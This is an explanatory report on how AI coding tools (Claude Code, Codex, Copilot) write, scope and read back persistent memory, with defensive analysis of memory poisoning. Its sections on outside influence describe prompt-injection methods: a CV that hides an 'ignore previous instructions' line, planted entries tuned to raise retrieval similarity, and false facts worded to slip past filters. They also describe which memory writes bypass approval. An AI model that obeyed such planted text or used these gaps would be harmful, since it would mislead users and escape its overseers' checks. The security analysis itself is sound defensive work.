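# Memory stores in deployed AI tools: who can write to them, what scope they cover and how they are read back

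## What a memory store is and the four questions to ask of one

Many AI tools now have a memory store, where they save text from one session to give to the model in a later one. Coding agents, which read, edit and run code at a user's request, save notes on a project's build commands and conventions. Chat assistants save facts about the user. Four questions cover most of the differences between stores: what triggers a write, who confirms it, what scope the entry has, and how the tool reads it back.

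### Why a model starts each session blank

A language model produces a reply from its weights, which are set in training, and its context window, which is the text available to it at that moment. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so the model does not retain what a user typed the day before. Even within a single conversation, continuity comes from outside the model. Anthropic's developer documentation explains that the Messages API, a programming interface for Claude models, is stateless by default, so developers have to send the whole conversation again with each request. Finished products do this out of the user's sight through a harness, the software around a model that assembles its context, runs its tools and manages its memory.

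When the user opens a new session, the harness starts a new context window, as described in Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code (copy of 24 November 2026). According to Anthropic's undated guide to the context window, a file of standing instructions, the agent's own earlier notes, the names of outside tools and short descriptions of skills can all load before the user types anything. The instructions and notes are there because a store outside the window kept them.

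A larger context window would not replace a memory store. It helps a model recall what came earlier in the same session, but its contents do not carry over to the next one (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*).

### A store, a write function and a retrieval function

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) models an agent's memory as three parts, (*S*, *W*, *R*). *S* is the store. *W* is the write function, which produces an update to the store from the context. *R* is the retrieval function, which takes a query and returns a subset of the stored entries, possibly none.

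Suppose a developer tells a coding agent that a project installs its packages with pnpm, not npm. The write step *W* turns the remark into a line of text, and the store *S* keeps it. When the developer asks for a new library a week later, the read step *R* returns the line and the harness places it in the context window. The agent then uses pnpm because the model reads that line, although the model itself has not changed.

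A slightly fuller version comes from Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*. They write the user's input as *U* = (*q*, *d*), where *q* is the request and *d* is any document, web page or other material that comes with it. Then

*M′* = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

*y* = *G*(*U′*, *R*(*U′*, *M′*))

The first line gives the store *M′* after a session as the old entries plus whatever *W* drew from the input. The second gives the reply *y* in a later session, which the model *G* produces from the new input *U′* and the entries that *R* selected. The union sign is a simplification because it only adds entries. In Mem0, a memory tool for developers, the model can also update an entry, delete one or do nothing, as Lin and colleagues note, citing its 2025 paper.

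*W* can be the model, calling a memory tool during a conversation, or a separate program that monitors the conversation and afterwards selects what to keep. A person can also bypass *W* by editing an instruction file, the text file of standing instructions that many coding agents load.

### What triggers a write

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which an agent writes to long-term memory, distinguished by what triggers the write and what determines its content.

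An **explicit instruction** can both trigger a write to memory and supply its content. For example, when a user types "remember that I prefer short commit messages", the agent stores that preference.

**Standing policy in the system prompt.** A tool's maker can use the system prompt, the text placed ahead of the conversation, to tell the model to save whatever seems relevant or important. Any incoming content can then trigger a write if the model judges that it qualifies. GitHub (2026) gave a harmless example in its 9 January account of the memory system for its coding assistant, Copilot. While reviewing a proposed change, the agent sees the same version number altered in three files and, without being asked, stores the fact that the three must match.

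When a long session fills the context window, the harness has the model summarise it to free space. This is called **compaction**, and some agents also save material to memory when it happens. After an afternoon of work on a database, the summary might record that the team is keeping the old customer table until March. A size limit or the end of the session triggers this write, so its timing may have nothing to do with the importance of what was said.

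An agent can turn a finished task into a procedure. For example, it might work out how to convert a folder of receipts into an expenses sheet, recover from an error on the way, and save the steps as a skill that it can load next month. The agent saves a skill when it works out a new workflow, recovers from an error, is corrected by the user or finishes a task successfully.

An explicit instruction produces a direct write, in which the instruction specifies what to store. The other three channels produce inferred writes, in which the model or a background process chooses what to store.

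Some writes are harder to classify. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* (copy of 18 November 2026), the documentation for a widely used code editor, suggests asking the agent to find out how a repository verifies changes and then remember the command. Dash and colleagues would classify this as explicit instruction, because that is how they classify a user's request to save an experience as a skill. But the agent finds the command and words the entry. A user can ask for a memory without knowing what it will contain, so it is worth recording who started a write separately from who chose its content.

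### Who confirms it

Under the strictest arrangement, the tool stores nothing until a person agrees. Copilot's memory-writing tool has a permission prompt that works this way. Since May 2026, the prompt has also shown whether the entry will be a preference that only the user sees or a fact visible to every contributor, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026). This matters because a person may be willing to keep a note privately but not to share it with colleagues.

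A write notice requires no response from the user. Claude Code (24 November 2026) shows messages such as "Saved 2 memories" as the agent updates its files. These messages give only a count, so the user has to open the files to read the entries.

With later review, users have to check the stored entries themselves. The tool provides a list or a file where they can correct or delete entries. Claude Code has a command that opens its memory files, and Copilot users can see their stored preferences in their personal settings, according to GitHub's undated documentation. A wrong entry can keep affecting sessions until someone checks.

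Some tools write to memory without any confirmation. Dash and colleagues describe this as typical of the agent designs they analysed, in which text goes straight into storage once the model has decided to write it. A separate memory manager makes checking even harder because, as Pulipaka and colleagues observe, the system has already taken in the material by the time the manager runs.

A product can notify people when it writes to memory and also let them review entries later, as Claude Code does. Only approval before the write can keep a bad entry out, and only if the person reads the approval request.

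### What scope it lands in

Scope is the set of sessions and people that an entry can reach.

| Scope | Reach | Example, with date of documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Session | The current conversation | A plan file in VS Code's local session memory (18 November 2026) |
| Project, private | One person's work in one repository, folder or chat project | Claude Code's own notes, kept per repository on one machine (24 November 2026) |
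| Project, shared | Everyone who works on the project with the tool | Copilot's repository facts (18 November 2026) |
| User | One person, across all projects | Copilot's user preferences (18 November 2026) |
| Organisation | Everyone the organisation's administrators cover | A Claude Code instruction file that administrators install on developers' machines (24 November 2026) |

Session scope is a borderline case. Text kept only for the current conversation isn't available in later sessions, so strictly it is working space rather than a memory store, although makers often list it with the other scopes.

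You can't reliably tell from a memory store's label who else can read its entries. Microsoft's documentation uses "repository memory" in two senses on the same page. In the editor's older local system, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, the term means files on the user's own machine. In Copilot Memory, it means facts shared with other people who have access to the repository and use the feature. Microsoft therefore warns users not to store credentials or sensitive personal information in Copilot Memory.

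For a shared store, the right to write and the right to read need separate answers. In the system that GitHub described in January 2026, only the actions of contributors with write permission could create memories for a repository, while anyone with read permission could start a task that used them. Lin and colleagues state the reading half as a formal requirement. For any query *q* from a person or agent π,

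*R*(*q*, π, *M*) ⊆ {*m* ∈ *M* : π ∈ scope(*m*)}

Retrieval may return only entries whose authorised audience includes whoever is asking. A separate condition for writing requires every entry to have an authenticated source that had permission to write it. A store can meet either condition and fail the other, for example by showing entries only to the right colleagues but accepting them from a stranger's web page.

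### How it is read back

The simplest way to read a memory store back is to load all of it. As of 24 November 2026, Claude Code starts by loading in full the instruction files in the working folder and the folders above it, skipping any file over 4 MiB. The loaded text is certain to be in the context window, but the model may not follow it. Anthropic describes these files as context, not enforced configuration, and advises keeping each one under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence.

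A capped index limits how much context space memory takes up. For the notes that Claude Code writes itself, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of an index file at the start of a session, whichever comes first. The remaining entries stay on disk but aren't loaded. The agent reads the details on demand, opening separate topic files when it decides it needs them. This uses little space, but a relevant note has no effect if the agent never looks for it.

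Similarity search suits stores too large to list. The system converts each entry and each query into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with related meanings lie close together, and returns the entries nearest to the query. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when the embeddings *a* and *b* point in the same direction. An entry can resemble the query and still be false or years out of date. An entry's wording also affects which queries retrieve it. Pulipaka and colleagues used this by rewriting planted entries to raise their average similarity to questions a user was likely to ask.

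Checking a memory before use is an extra step that can follow any of these paths. Copilot's repository facts cite specific lines of code. In GitHub's January 2026 account, the harness loads the most recent facts when a session starts and prompts the agent to check the cited lines before applying a fact. If the code contradicts the fact, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. This works for claims about code because the agent can compare them with the code itself, whereas a note that a user likes short answers has no cited lines to check.

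How a tool reads its memory back affects safety as well as convenience. Dash and colleagues compared an agent that loads its memory into every session with one that searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. They found that planted entries influenced the first agent more often, and they give this difference as one reason.

### How an outsider can influence a store

Prompt injection is text in outside content that a model treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on 8 December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. This can work because a model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, with no built-in boundary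 between instructions and data.

An outsider can reach a memory store without access to the system, as the candidate did with the recruiter's, because the write function takes the context as its input and the context includes material that other people wrote. Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful text into a store so that it affects later sessions. Pulipaka and colleagues model an attacker who controls only *d*, the document that the user hands to the assistant. This attacker cannot read or edit the store and is absent from the later conversation. For the attack to work, the system must write the planted entry, a later query must retrieve it, and the model must act on it. Each of these steps can fail independently.

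This attack differs from ordinary prompt injection in two ways. The hostile document has to be in the context window only once, because its effect persists through the store. The text also doesn't have to look like a command. Dash and colleagues give the example of a network guide that says re-entering one's password at a certain web address is standard procedure. An agent whose policy is to save useful facts may store that claim, and a filter that looks for suspicious instructions is likely to miss it.

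Outsiders can also influence a memory store without hostile intent. According to GitHub, Copilot can save facts to memory from proposed changes that maintainers closed without merging. GitHub relies on checking these facts against the current code before use to keep unsupported ones from affecting the agent.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Makers' documentation is the best source for what a product is meant to do on the date of the page, including which scopes exist, who may delete an entry and where the files are stored. It is a weak source for how often a model saves something unasked, or whether a safeguard holds under attack. Lin and colleagues make this distinction when discussing MemOS, a memory system that shares authors with their survey. The MemOS paper describes version histories and separate permissions for reading, writing and sharing, but Lin and colleagues think only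 tests could establish how much protection the system actually provides. Source code is more exact than documentation because it shows the prompts and limits in a given version. But if a prompt tells the model to save what is important, the code doesn't show what the model will save.

Records of real use, such as exported chat histories, can show how often people ask the assistant to save a memory and how often it saves one unprompted. But they cover only the people who supplied them, who may not be typical, and they seldom show why a particular memory was saved.

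Controlled experiments are better for identifying causes, because the researcher can change one thing and keep the rest constant, but their percentages are specific to the set-up. Dash and colleagues ran both of their agents on a single model and left out stores that several users share. For email, Slack and web browsing, they placed the planted text in a labelled block beside the user's question instead of having the agent fetch it. They also counted later influence only among the cases in which the write succeeded. If half of all planted entries were stored and 40% of those changed a later answer, the whole attack would have worked 20% of the time.

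Case reports show that something happened, or could happen, in a real product. For example, *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from the software security non-profit OWASP, describes how Cisco researchers found that a routine developer workflow in Claude Code could turn into a lasting prompt injection. One such demonstration is enough to refute a claim that a store is closed to outsiders. However, it doesn't show how often the problem occurs, and the maker may have fixed it since.

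## Documentation of memory kept on the developer's machine: Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex both keep memory as text files on the developer's machine. Each has instruction files, written mostly by people, and a separate store of notes written by the model. The Claude Code documentation runs to 24 November 2026. The Codex documentation dates from April to June 2026, so its details are more likely to have changed since.

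### Where CLAUDE.md files go and who can write them

Claude Code's instruction file is CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* (copy of June 2026) lists four locations for this file. In the paths below, `~` stands for the developer's home folder and `.` for the project folder.

| Location | Path | Who can write it | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed policy | A system folder, such as `/etc/claude-code/CLAUDE.md` on Linux | Administrators who install files on the machine | All users of the machine, in every repository |
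| User | `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` | The developer | That developer, in all projects |
| Project | `./CLAUDE.md` or `./.claude/CLAUDE.md` | Anyone who can get a change into the repository | Everyone who works on the project |
| Local | `./CLAUDE.local.md` | The developer | That developer, in this project |

The project file has the widest range of possible writers. It is shared through version control with the rest of the repository, so a developer's next update brings in edits from colleagues and any from outside contributors that a maintainer has merged. Developers have to keep the local file private themselves by adding it to `.gitignore`, the list of files that the version control system Git leaves out. A developer who forgets can commit it with their other changes.

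A setting lets developers skip CLAUDE.md files they don't need, but not the managed file. However, according to Anthropic's documentation of 24 November 2026, the managed text doesn't load if a developer starts a session with CLAUDE.md loading turned off altogether. Organisations should therefore use the managed file for guidance and put anything they need to enforce in managed settings, which the program applies regardless of what the model does.

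The model can write these files too. A user can ask it to "add this to CLAUDE.md", or run the `/init` command, which has the model examine the codebase and draft a first version. `/init` also takes in relevant parts of instruction files for other tools, including Cursor and Copilot. The `/import` command appends a one-time copy of another agent's instruction files. A CLAUDE.md file can therefore contain text that its owner neither wrote nor read closely. The audit command, `/doctor prompt-audit`, reports outdated or conflicting instructions and proposes edits, but changes nothing until the user asks.

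### How instruction files load

Claude Code reads the files in the order of the table, from managed policy to local, and joins them into one text, so no file replaces another. Within the folder tree, it works down to the folder where the developer launched it. For a session started in `foo/bar/`, the text of `foo/CLAUDE.md` comes before that of `foo/bar/CLAUDE.md`. In each folder, the local file comes after the shared one.

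This leaves conflicts unresolved. If the user file asks for tabs and the project file asks for spaces, the model receives both instructions. In April 2026, Anthropic still wrote that more specific locations take precedence over broader ones, although the same page warned that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules. By November, Anthropic described only the order in which files load, and added that Claude may follow either rule when a user rule and a project rule conflict. Neither a developer's private file nor the team's file can therefore be relied on to override the other.

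The harness delivers the text of CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt. Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a separate model that reviews actions before they run. According to Anthropic's documentation of permission modes (24 November 2026), the requests that Claude Code sends to this classifier include the user's messages, most tool calls and the content of CLAUDE.md. They leave out the results of tool calls so that text from a hostile web page cannot reach the classifier directly. However, any line that someone manages to add to CLAUDE.md is sent to the classifier with the rest of the file.

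A CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder enters the context window only when the agent reads, writes or edits another file there. The size limit for these files depends on the model's context window, and is 40,000 characters for a window of 200,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes). If a file exceeds the limit, the harness passes on only the start, with a note to read the rest, and the later instructions have no effect until the agent does so.

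Teams can also split instructions into topic files in a `.claude/rules/` folder and attach a path pattern to each. For example, a rule with the pattern `src/api/**/*.ts` loads only when the agent works with a matching TypeScript file. If the header containing the pattern has a syntax error, Claude Code ignores the header and loads the rule in every session, as it does with any rule that has no pattern.

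A CLAUDE.md file can import other files by naming them after an `@` sign, and those files can import more, up to four hops deep. The limit was five hops in the April copy of Anthropic's documentation. Imported text loads together with the file that imports it, so imports help organise a long file but don't save space in the context window.

After compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and returns it to the context window. It reloads path-scoped rules and CLAUDE.md files in subfolders when it next works with a matching file. An instruction that the user gave only in conversation may disappear, so Anthropic advises adding it to CLAUDE.md.

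### AGENTS.md in Claude Code

AGENTS.md is an instruction file that several coding agents read, including Codex. In June 2026, Claude Code did not read it directly, and Anthropic told developers to import it into a CLAUDE.md file. From version 2.1.277, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md by default if there is no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it. The user's personal CLAUDE.md and the managed file don't count in this check, so both load alongside AGENTS.md.

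If a team relies on AGENTS.md and one developer adds a CLAUDE.local.md file, for example to record the address of a test server, Claude Code by default stops reading AGENTS.md for that developer. The developer may not notice that Claude Code is no longer reading the team's rules. A setting makes it read both files.

This change also affects who can write to the agent's context. A repository may have an AGENTS.md that its maintainers wrote for another tool. Previously, Claude Code loaded that file only if someone had set up an import, but now updating the program is enough for it to load the file. In an interactive session, Claude Code shows the path of the AGENTS.md it has loaded.

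### What Claude saves in auto memory

Claude Code's other store is auto memory, which consists of notes that Claude writes for itself. It is on by default in local sessions. Anthropic lists four kinds of note:

- the user's role, expertise and working preferences
- corrections the user gives and approaches the user confirms
- ongoing work, deadlines and decisions that the code and its history don't reveal
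- where to find information outside the project, such as an issue tracker.

Claude saves facts it thinks would be useful in a future conversation, so it doesn't save something in every session. It skips anything already in CLAUDE.md and facts it can work out from the codebase, including architecture, file paths and debugging fixes. In June, Anthropic still listed debugging insights and architecture notes among the things Claude saves. The newer policy should leave fewer notes that go out of date when the code changes, but it makes memory rely more on facts about people and plans, which Claude cannot check against a file.

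A direct request to remember something also goes to auto memory unless the user names CLAUDE.md. If a developer types "always use pnpm, not npm", the preference becomes a note on that developer's machine, so colleagues who open the same repository won't have it.

All subfolders and worktrees (extra working copies) of a Git repository share one memory folder. The folder stays on one machine, so a developer who works on a laptop and a desktop builds up two separate sets of notes, and neither is available in a cloud session.

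The folder contains an index file, MEMORY.md, and one topic file for each memory. After Claude writes to the index, the harness checks it against the loading limit of 200 lines or 25 KB. If the index is near the limit, the harness sends Claude a reminder to shorten it. If it is over the limit, the write still succeeds, but the harness returns an error with an instruction to rewrite the file, because everything past the limit will not be loaded in the next session.

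Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but leaves memory files unchanged until the user or Claude edits or deletes them. The transcript that would explain why Claude wrote a note may therefore be deleted long before the note is. If a memory file has a standard header, Claude Code records when it last modified the file, which gives the user and the model some indication of how current its contents are.

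### Whether a memory write needs approval

Claude Code's notice of a memory write now gives only a count. In the June copy of Anthropic's documentation, it read "Writing memory". The user isn't asked for approval in either version. But auto memory consists of files, and Claude Code has a general permission system for file edits, so whether a memory write needs approval depends on how that system treats the memory folder.

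The two most relevant permission modes are manual mode, which asks the user before most file edits, and auto mode, which lets the agent edit files in the working folder without asking and sends most other actions to the classifier. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code start in auto mode by default on every plan.

Stricter rules apply to protected paths such as `.claude`, and the default memory folder lies inside `~/.claude`. In the September 2026 copy, Anthropic listed only one exception, for Claude's own worktrees. Taken literally, those rules would have made Manual mode prompt for every memory write and auto mode send each one to the classifier. That fits badly with a feature that Anthropic presented as needing no effort from the user. Either the exemption for memory came later, or the September list omitted it.

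In the November list, Anthropic now exempts Markdown files in the auto memory folder from protection. This most likely means that Claude writes these notes without approval in an ordinary session and that the user sees only the notice, though Anthropic does not promise that Manual mode never prompts for them. If the developer starts the session with the `--restricted` flag, the files are still protected and the classifier cannot approve the write.

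CLAUDE.md follows different rules, and they depend on which of its two permitted project locations a team has chosen:

| File the agent edits | Auto mode | Manual mode |
|---|---|---|
| `./CLAUDE.md` in the working folder | No prompt, as for any project file | Prompt |
| `./.claude/CLAUDE.md` | Classifier reviews the edit | Prompt |
| Notes in the auto memory folder | Exempt from protection; probably no prompt | Exempt from protection; probably no prompt |

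`./CLAUDE.md` (first row) is not among the protected files, so in the default mode the agent can change it as freely as any source file. The next session loads the changed file in full, and after a commit the change reaches the whole team. An edit that put the same text in the `.claude` folder would go to the classifier first. A team that reviews changes before merging them may catch a bad edit, but the developer's own next session may load it before that review.

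Developers can probably add a confirmation step for auto memory. Under the general permission rules (Anthropic, copy of 31 October 2026), an ask rule makes Claude Code prompt before a matching action, and a rule for edits can name a path in the home folder. Explicit ask rules still force a prompt in auto mode. An ask rule for the memory folder should therefore make Claude Code prompt before each of Claude's edits there. It would not stop a script that opens the files itself.

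Users can turn auto memory off for all projects with a switch in the `/memory` command, or for a single project with a setting.

### Subagent memory and consolidation

A subagent is a helper with its own context window that handles tasks from the main agent, such as reviewing code. Subagents don't load the main conversation's auto memory, except for a fork, which inherits the parent conversation. The developer can enable a separate memory folder for a subagent. According to Anthropic's undated page on subagents, a folder with user scope is in `~/.claude/agent-memory/`, and the subagent uses it to collect insights such as codebase patterns and recurring problems.

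Subagent memory can also have project scope, with its folder stored in the repository at `.claude/agent-memory/` so the team can share it through version control. Anthropic also exempts this folder from its protected paths. A reviewing subagent might therefore save, without a prompt, a note that the team tolerates a certain kind of warning, and a colleague might receive it with the next commit. The note stays private until then, and the commit is the only step that requires a person to act.

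Anthropic has also released a consolidation feature, Dreams, as a research preview. It is part of Managed Agents, a service for developers who build on Claude, and does not apply to Claude Code's local files. *Claude Code Memory*, a guide from Vectorize, a company that sells memory tools, describes how it works. The developer submits one memory store and between 1 and 100 past sessions. Some minutes later the job returns a new store and leaves the old one unchanged, so the developer can inspect the result and discard it. Claude Code itself displays the line "Improved N memories", which suggests that it also revises existing notes. The line now lists the individual files only in verbose mode.

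### Dialogs that control loading

Claude Code's other approval dialogs for memory files control which files and folders the harness will use. Accepting one does not approve the writing of any particular entry.

If a project's CLAUDE.md imports files from outside the working folder, Claude Code lists them and asks for approval the first time. If the user declines, the imports stay off and Claude Code doesn't ask again. Anthropic says this protects users from files that other people commit to a shared project. Rule files stored elsewhere that a project links to need the same approval. Imports in the developer's own user file generally load without approval, on the assumption that the developer wrote them.

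The dialog doesn't cover ordinary text in the project's CLAUDE.md or imports from inside the project. It also appears only once, so later edits to a file the user has already approved don't trigger it.

The workspace trust dialog asks whether the user trusts a project folder. Several features stay off until the user accepts, including a project setting that moves the auto memory folder. In April 2026, Claude Code did not accept this setting from a project's shared settings file, so that a shared project couldn't redirect memory writes to sensitive locations. By June, it accepted the setting once the user had trusted the folder. A stranger's repository can now change where Claude loads and saves its notes if the user accepts the dialog, which most people see as a formality.

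A stricter setting blocks reads outside the working folders. While it is on, Claude Code doesn't load memory from a folder specified by the repository or save memory there. Anthropic explains that the trust dialog appears only in interactive sessions, so developers who run Claude Code from a script never see it. Anthropic tells them to decide beforehand what a repository they didn't write may run on their machine.

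None of these dialogs prompts the user to check whether a note is true or where it came from. They might not have helped with the flaw Cisco's researchers reported.

### Codex: required rules and optional memories

OpenAI separates instructions from notes more clearly. Its documentation page *Memories* (copy of 26 May 2026) tells teams to keep required guidance in AGENTS.md or in documents stored with the code. It describes generated memories as a "helpful local recall layer" that should not be the only source of a rule that must always apply. This advice makes sense because Codex selects among its memories and drops some over time.

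Codex's memories are off by default. Users have to enable them in the settings or in a configuration file, and at launch they were not available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. Once memories are on, Codex can store preferences, recurring workflows, the technologies in use, project conventions and known pitfalls. Users consent to the feature as a whole when they enable it, and Codex doesn't ask them about each entry.

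Codex keeps its memory files in `~/.codex/memories/`, a single store for the user. An earlier migration plan from the Codex developers, preserved in a Codex fork called *Agent IDE*, specifies one shared root with no separate store for each folder. Claude Code, by contrast, separates notes by repository. A developer who works for two clients therefore has both clients' material in the same Codex store. The model might still apply each note only where it fits, but no folder boundary enforces this.

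### The two phases of a Codex memory

The README file in the Codex repository, OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), describes memory generation as of 27 April 2026. Codex generates memories in the background, beginning when the user starts a new session. It skips temporary sessions and subagent sessions.

The first phase processes each past conversation separately. Codex selects recent threads that have been idle long enough to assume work on them has stopped. It filters each thread down to the items relevant to memory and sends them to a model, which returns a detailed memory and a compact summary. Codex then removes secrets from both and saves them in a local database. If the model finds nothing worth keeping, the run still counts as successful.

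The second phase combines memories from the first. Codex leaves out those that have gone unused for too long, ranks the rest by how often and then how recently they have been used, and selects a limited number. It writes these to files and compares the files with the last successful version. If nothing has changed, it stops. Otherwise it starts a consolidation agent, which receives the list of differences and updates the main memory files.

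According to the migration plan in *Agent IDE*, Codex processed a thread only if it had been idle for at least 12 hours and updated within the past 30 days, though these numbers may have changed since. If a developer stopped work at six on Monday evening, a new session at eight would be too early for Codex to process the thread. A session at nine on Tuesday morning would start the job, but the job runs while the developer is working, so that session would probably begin without the new memory. Codex can also postpone the job if the user is close to a usage limit.

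The consolidation agent runs with no approvals, no network access and local write access only. If a thread contains hostile text, these limits should stop the agent from sending data to an outsider while it runs. They don't stop it from writing a false statement into a file that a later session will read, because its task is to write to those files.

### How Codex reads memories back

Codex inserts memory into a session as developer instructions, according to OpenAI's README. Application makers normally use this channel to direct the model. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, which has less authority. The choice of channel could affect how readily a model follows a bad note, but measuring that would require tests with planted text.

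The code that reads memories back also looks for citations of them and classifies how the agent uses them. The second phase later ranks memories by use. This is a sensible way to discard notes that nobody needs, but it works poorly for wrong ones, since a mistaken note about a common task may get used every day. The consolidation agent or the user has to correct such a note.

Correcting memory by hand is less straightforward in Codex than in Claude Code, where Anthropic invites users to edit or delete the notes at any time. OpenAI describes the Codex files as generated state. It says users can inspect them but shouldn't rely on editing them as the main way to control memory.

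### Controls on what Codex remembers

Users can run the `/memories` command to choose whether a thread may use existing memories and whether Codex may generate new ones from it. A confidential task, for example, can draw on existing memories without producing new ones. More general settings offer the same two choices.

Codex's secret redaction gives limited protection because it works on the fields the extraction model has generated, after that model has read the thread. OpenAI still tells users not to store secrets in memories and to review the files before sharing them.

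The most relevant control for prompt injection is a setting named `disable_on_external_context`. When it is true, Codex keeps any thread that used MCP tools, web search or similar outside context out of memory generation. Because the rule depends on where the material came from and not on what it says, it is useful against the kind of attack that Dash and colleagues described, in which planted text looks like an ordinary fact. The drawback is that a single web search excludes the whole thread, however long or valuable it is.

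The setting probably doesn't exclude all outside text, because the agent can read other people's writing in a newly downloaded repository without using web search or an MCP tool. Separately, Codex loads a project's own configuration file only when the user trusts the project, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

### Chronicle: memories from the screen

Chronicle extends Codex memories to what is on the user's screen. OpenAI's *Chronicle* (copy of 3 June 2026) describes the feature as an opt-in research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers on macOS, not yet available in the EU, the UK or Switzerland. To enable it, the user must turn on memories, turn on Chronicle, accept a consent dialog and give Codex permission to record the screen and use the system's accessibility features. The user can pause it from the menu bar.

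While Chronicle runs, it saves screen captures in a temporary folder and deletes those more than six hours old. Background agents periodically summarise recent activity, which may involve processing selected screenshots, text recognised in them, timing information and local file paths on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI states that it doesn't keep the screenshots after processing unless the law requires it, and doesn't train on them. However, when Codex uses the resulting memories in a later session, OpenAI may use their content to improve its models if the user's settings allow it.

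Codex stores memories as unencrypted Markdown files on the user's machine, where other programs can read them. To remove a memory, the user deletes a file or edits the text out of it. OpenAI asks users not to add information by hand.

Chronicle accepts text from a wider range of people than any other memory store in Claude Code or Codex. Anyone who can put words on the user's screen, through a web page, an email or a shared document, can supply material for a memory. OpenAI warns that Chronicle increases the risk of prompt injection, and that Codex may follow malicious instructions on a site the user visits. The setting that excludes threads with web content may not help, because a page in the user's own browser may never have been part of a Codex thread. The consent dialog appears before the user or OpenAI can know what the screen will show, and pausing Chronicle works only if the user recognises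 sensitive or hostile content in time.

### A note during the session or a summary hours later

Claude Code's auto memory and Codex's memories can record the same fact at very different times. If a project's tests fail and the agent concludes that they need a local database, Claude may save a note at once. The developer sees the notice while the problem is still fresh and can open the file to check the wording. The note is also available to a session started a few minutes later.

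If the real cause turns out to be a wrong port number, the early note is wrong. Claude can correct it during the session, but only if it detects the error. Codex's extraction model has better evidence for what to store because it works from the whole thread, including the failed theory and the eventual fix. But the developer has moved on by then, so if the model still stores the wrong explanation, the error may go unnoticed until another session acts on it.

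The timing of saves also affects how easily users can trace outside text and whether the tool can exclude it. When Claude writes a note, the user may have just seen the web page that prompted it and can connect the two. Codex writes its summary hours later, which makes a planted statement harder to trace, but the delay lets it apply a rule that rejects a completed thread if the thread used the web. An agent that saves as it goes can't check what it will read later, although it could still decline to save anything after reading outside text.

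## Documentation of memory in code editors and shared repositories: Copilot, VS Code, Cursor and Windsurf

The notes that Claude Code and Codex write for themselves normally stay on one developer's machine. Copilot keeps its memories on GitHub's servers and shares some of them with everyone who uses the memory feature in the same repository. The code editors Cursor and Windsurf introduced automatic memories and later moved their users towards written rules.

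GitHub built Copilot Memory in stages and still called it a public preview in mid-2026. In January users had to switch it on, and it stored only facts about repositories. By early March it was on by default for individual subscribers (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*). On 15 May GitHub also gave these subscribers a store of personal preferences (*Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users*, 2026).

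### What a Copilot memory contains

Copilot's agents write a memory by calling a tool, `store_memory`, when they find something likely to affect later tasks. GitHub's January account works through the case of the three matching version numbers. An experienced developer opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can review before it is merged into the code. The version number v2.1.4 appears in a client file, a server file and the documentation. Copilot's review agent can then store an entry with four fields:

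| Field | Content in GitHub's example |
|---|---|
| Subject | "API version synchronization" |
| Fact | The version must match in the client, the server routes and the documentation |
| Citations | Line 12 of the client's constants file, line 8 of a server routes file and line 37 of the API reference |
| Reason | A mismatch can break the integration or cause subtle bugs, and knowing the three places helps future updates keep them in step |

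If another developer later changes the number in only one file, the review agent can point out the two that are missing.

The citations show only that the three numbers are equal. The model inferred from one pull request that they must stay equal. That inference is sensible here, but if a developer raised two unrelated time limits from 30 to 60 seconds in the same change, an agent could wrongly store a rule that the limits must match, and both of its citations would still be accurate.

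Copilot's agents share one memory store, so each can use what another has recorded, including any errors. For example, the review agent might record how a project names its log files, the cloud agent might follow that pattern when it builds a new service, and the command-line tool might use it to find the right log during debugging.

### Repository facts and user preferences

The two kinds of memory differ in who can cause them to be created and who receives them. The table is based on GitHub's documentation as of June 2026.

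| | Repository fact | User preference |
|---|---|---|
| Typical content | Build commands, conventions, architectural decisions | Commit style, tone of replies, favoured tools |
| Whose activity can produce it | A user with write access to the repository and memory enabled | Any user with memory enabled |
| Who receives it | Everyone with Copilot Memory in that repository | That user, in all repositories |
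| Use in code review | Yes | No |
| Check before use | Cited code on the current branch | The model's judgment |
| Who can delete it | Repository administrators | The user and, on company plans, administrators |

The write-access rule restricts who can start the process, but the text can come from someone else. If a maintainer asks Copilot to review a stranger's pull request, Copilot can keep a fact from it even if the maintainer closes the pull request without merging. It is therefore important to check stored facts before they are used.

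GitHub says that Copilot stores preferences that users state and ones they only imply. For example, if a developer keeps shortening the agent's commit messages, Copilot might infer and store a preference for short ones.

The permission prompt for `store_memory` has shown the scope since May 2026, but GitHub didn't specify when announcing the change which Copilot features show the prompt. It probably appears only in interactive sessions, such as those in the command-line tool, where a developer is present to respond. The cloud agent and the review agent often run unattended, and GitHub's version-number example includes no approval. However, the facts the review agent stores reach just as many people as those stored in interactive sessions.

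### How Copilot checks a memory before using it

Code changes constantly, and a fact that was true on one branch (a separate line of work in the same repository) may never become true on another. GitHub considered running a background service to merge duplicates, resolve conflicts, track branch status and remove stale entries. It decided that this would be complex and expensive at its scale, and that the system would still have to reconcile changes when an agent read a memory. Instead, the agent checks each fact before using it by reading the cited lines on the current branch. This added no significant delay in GitHub's testing.

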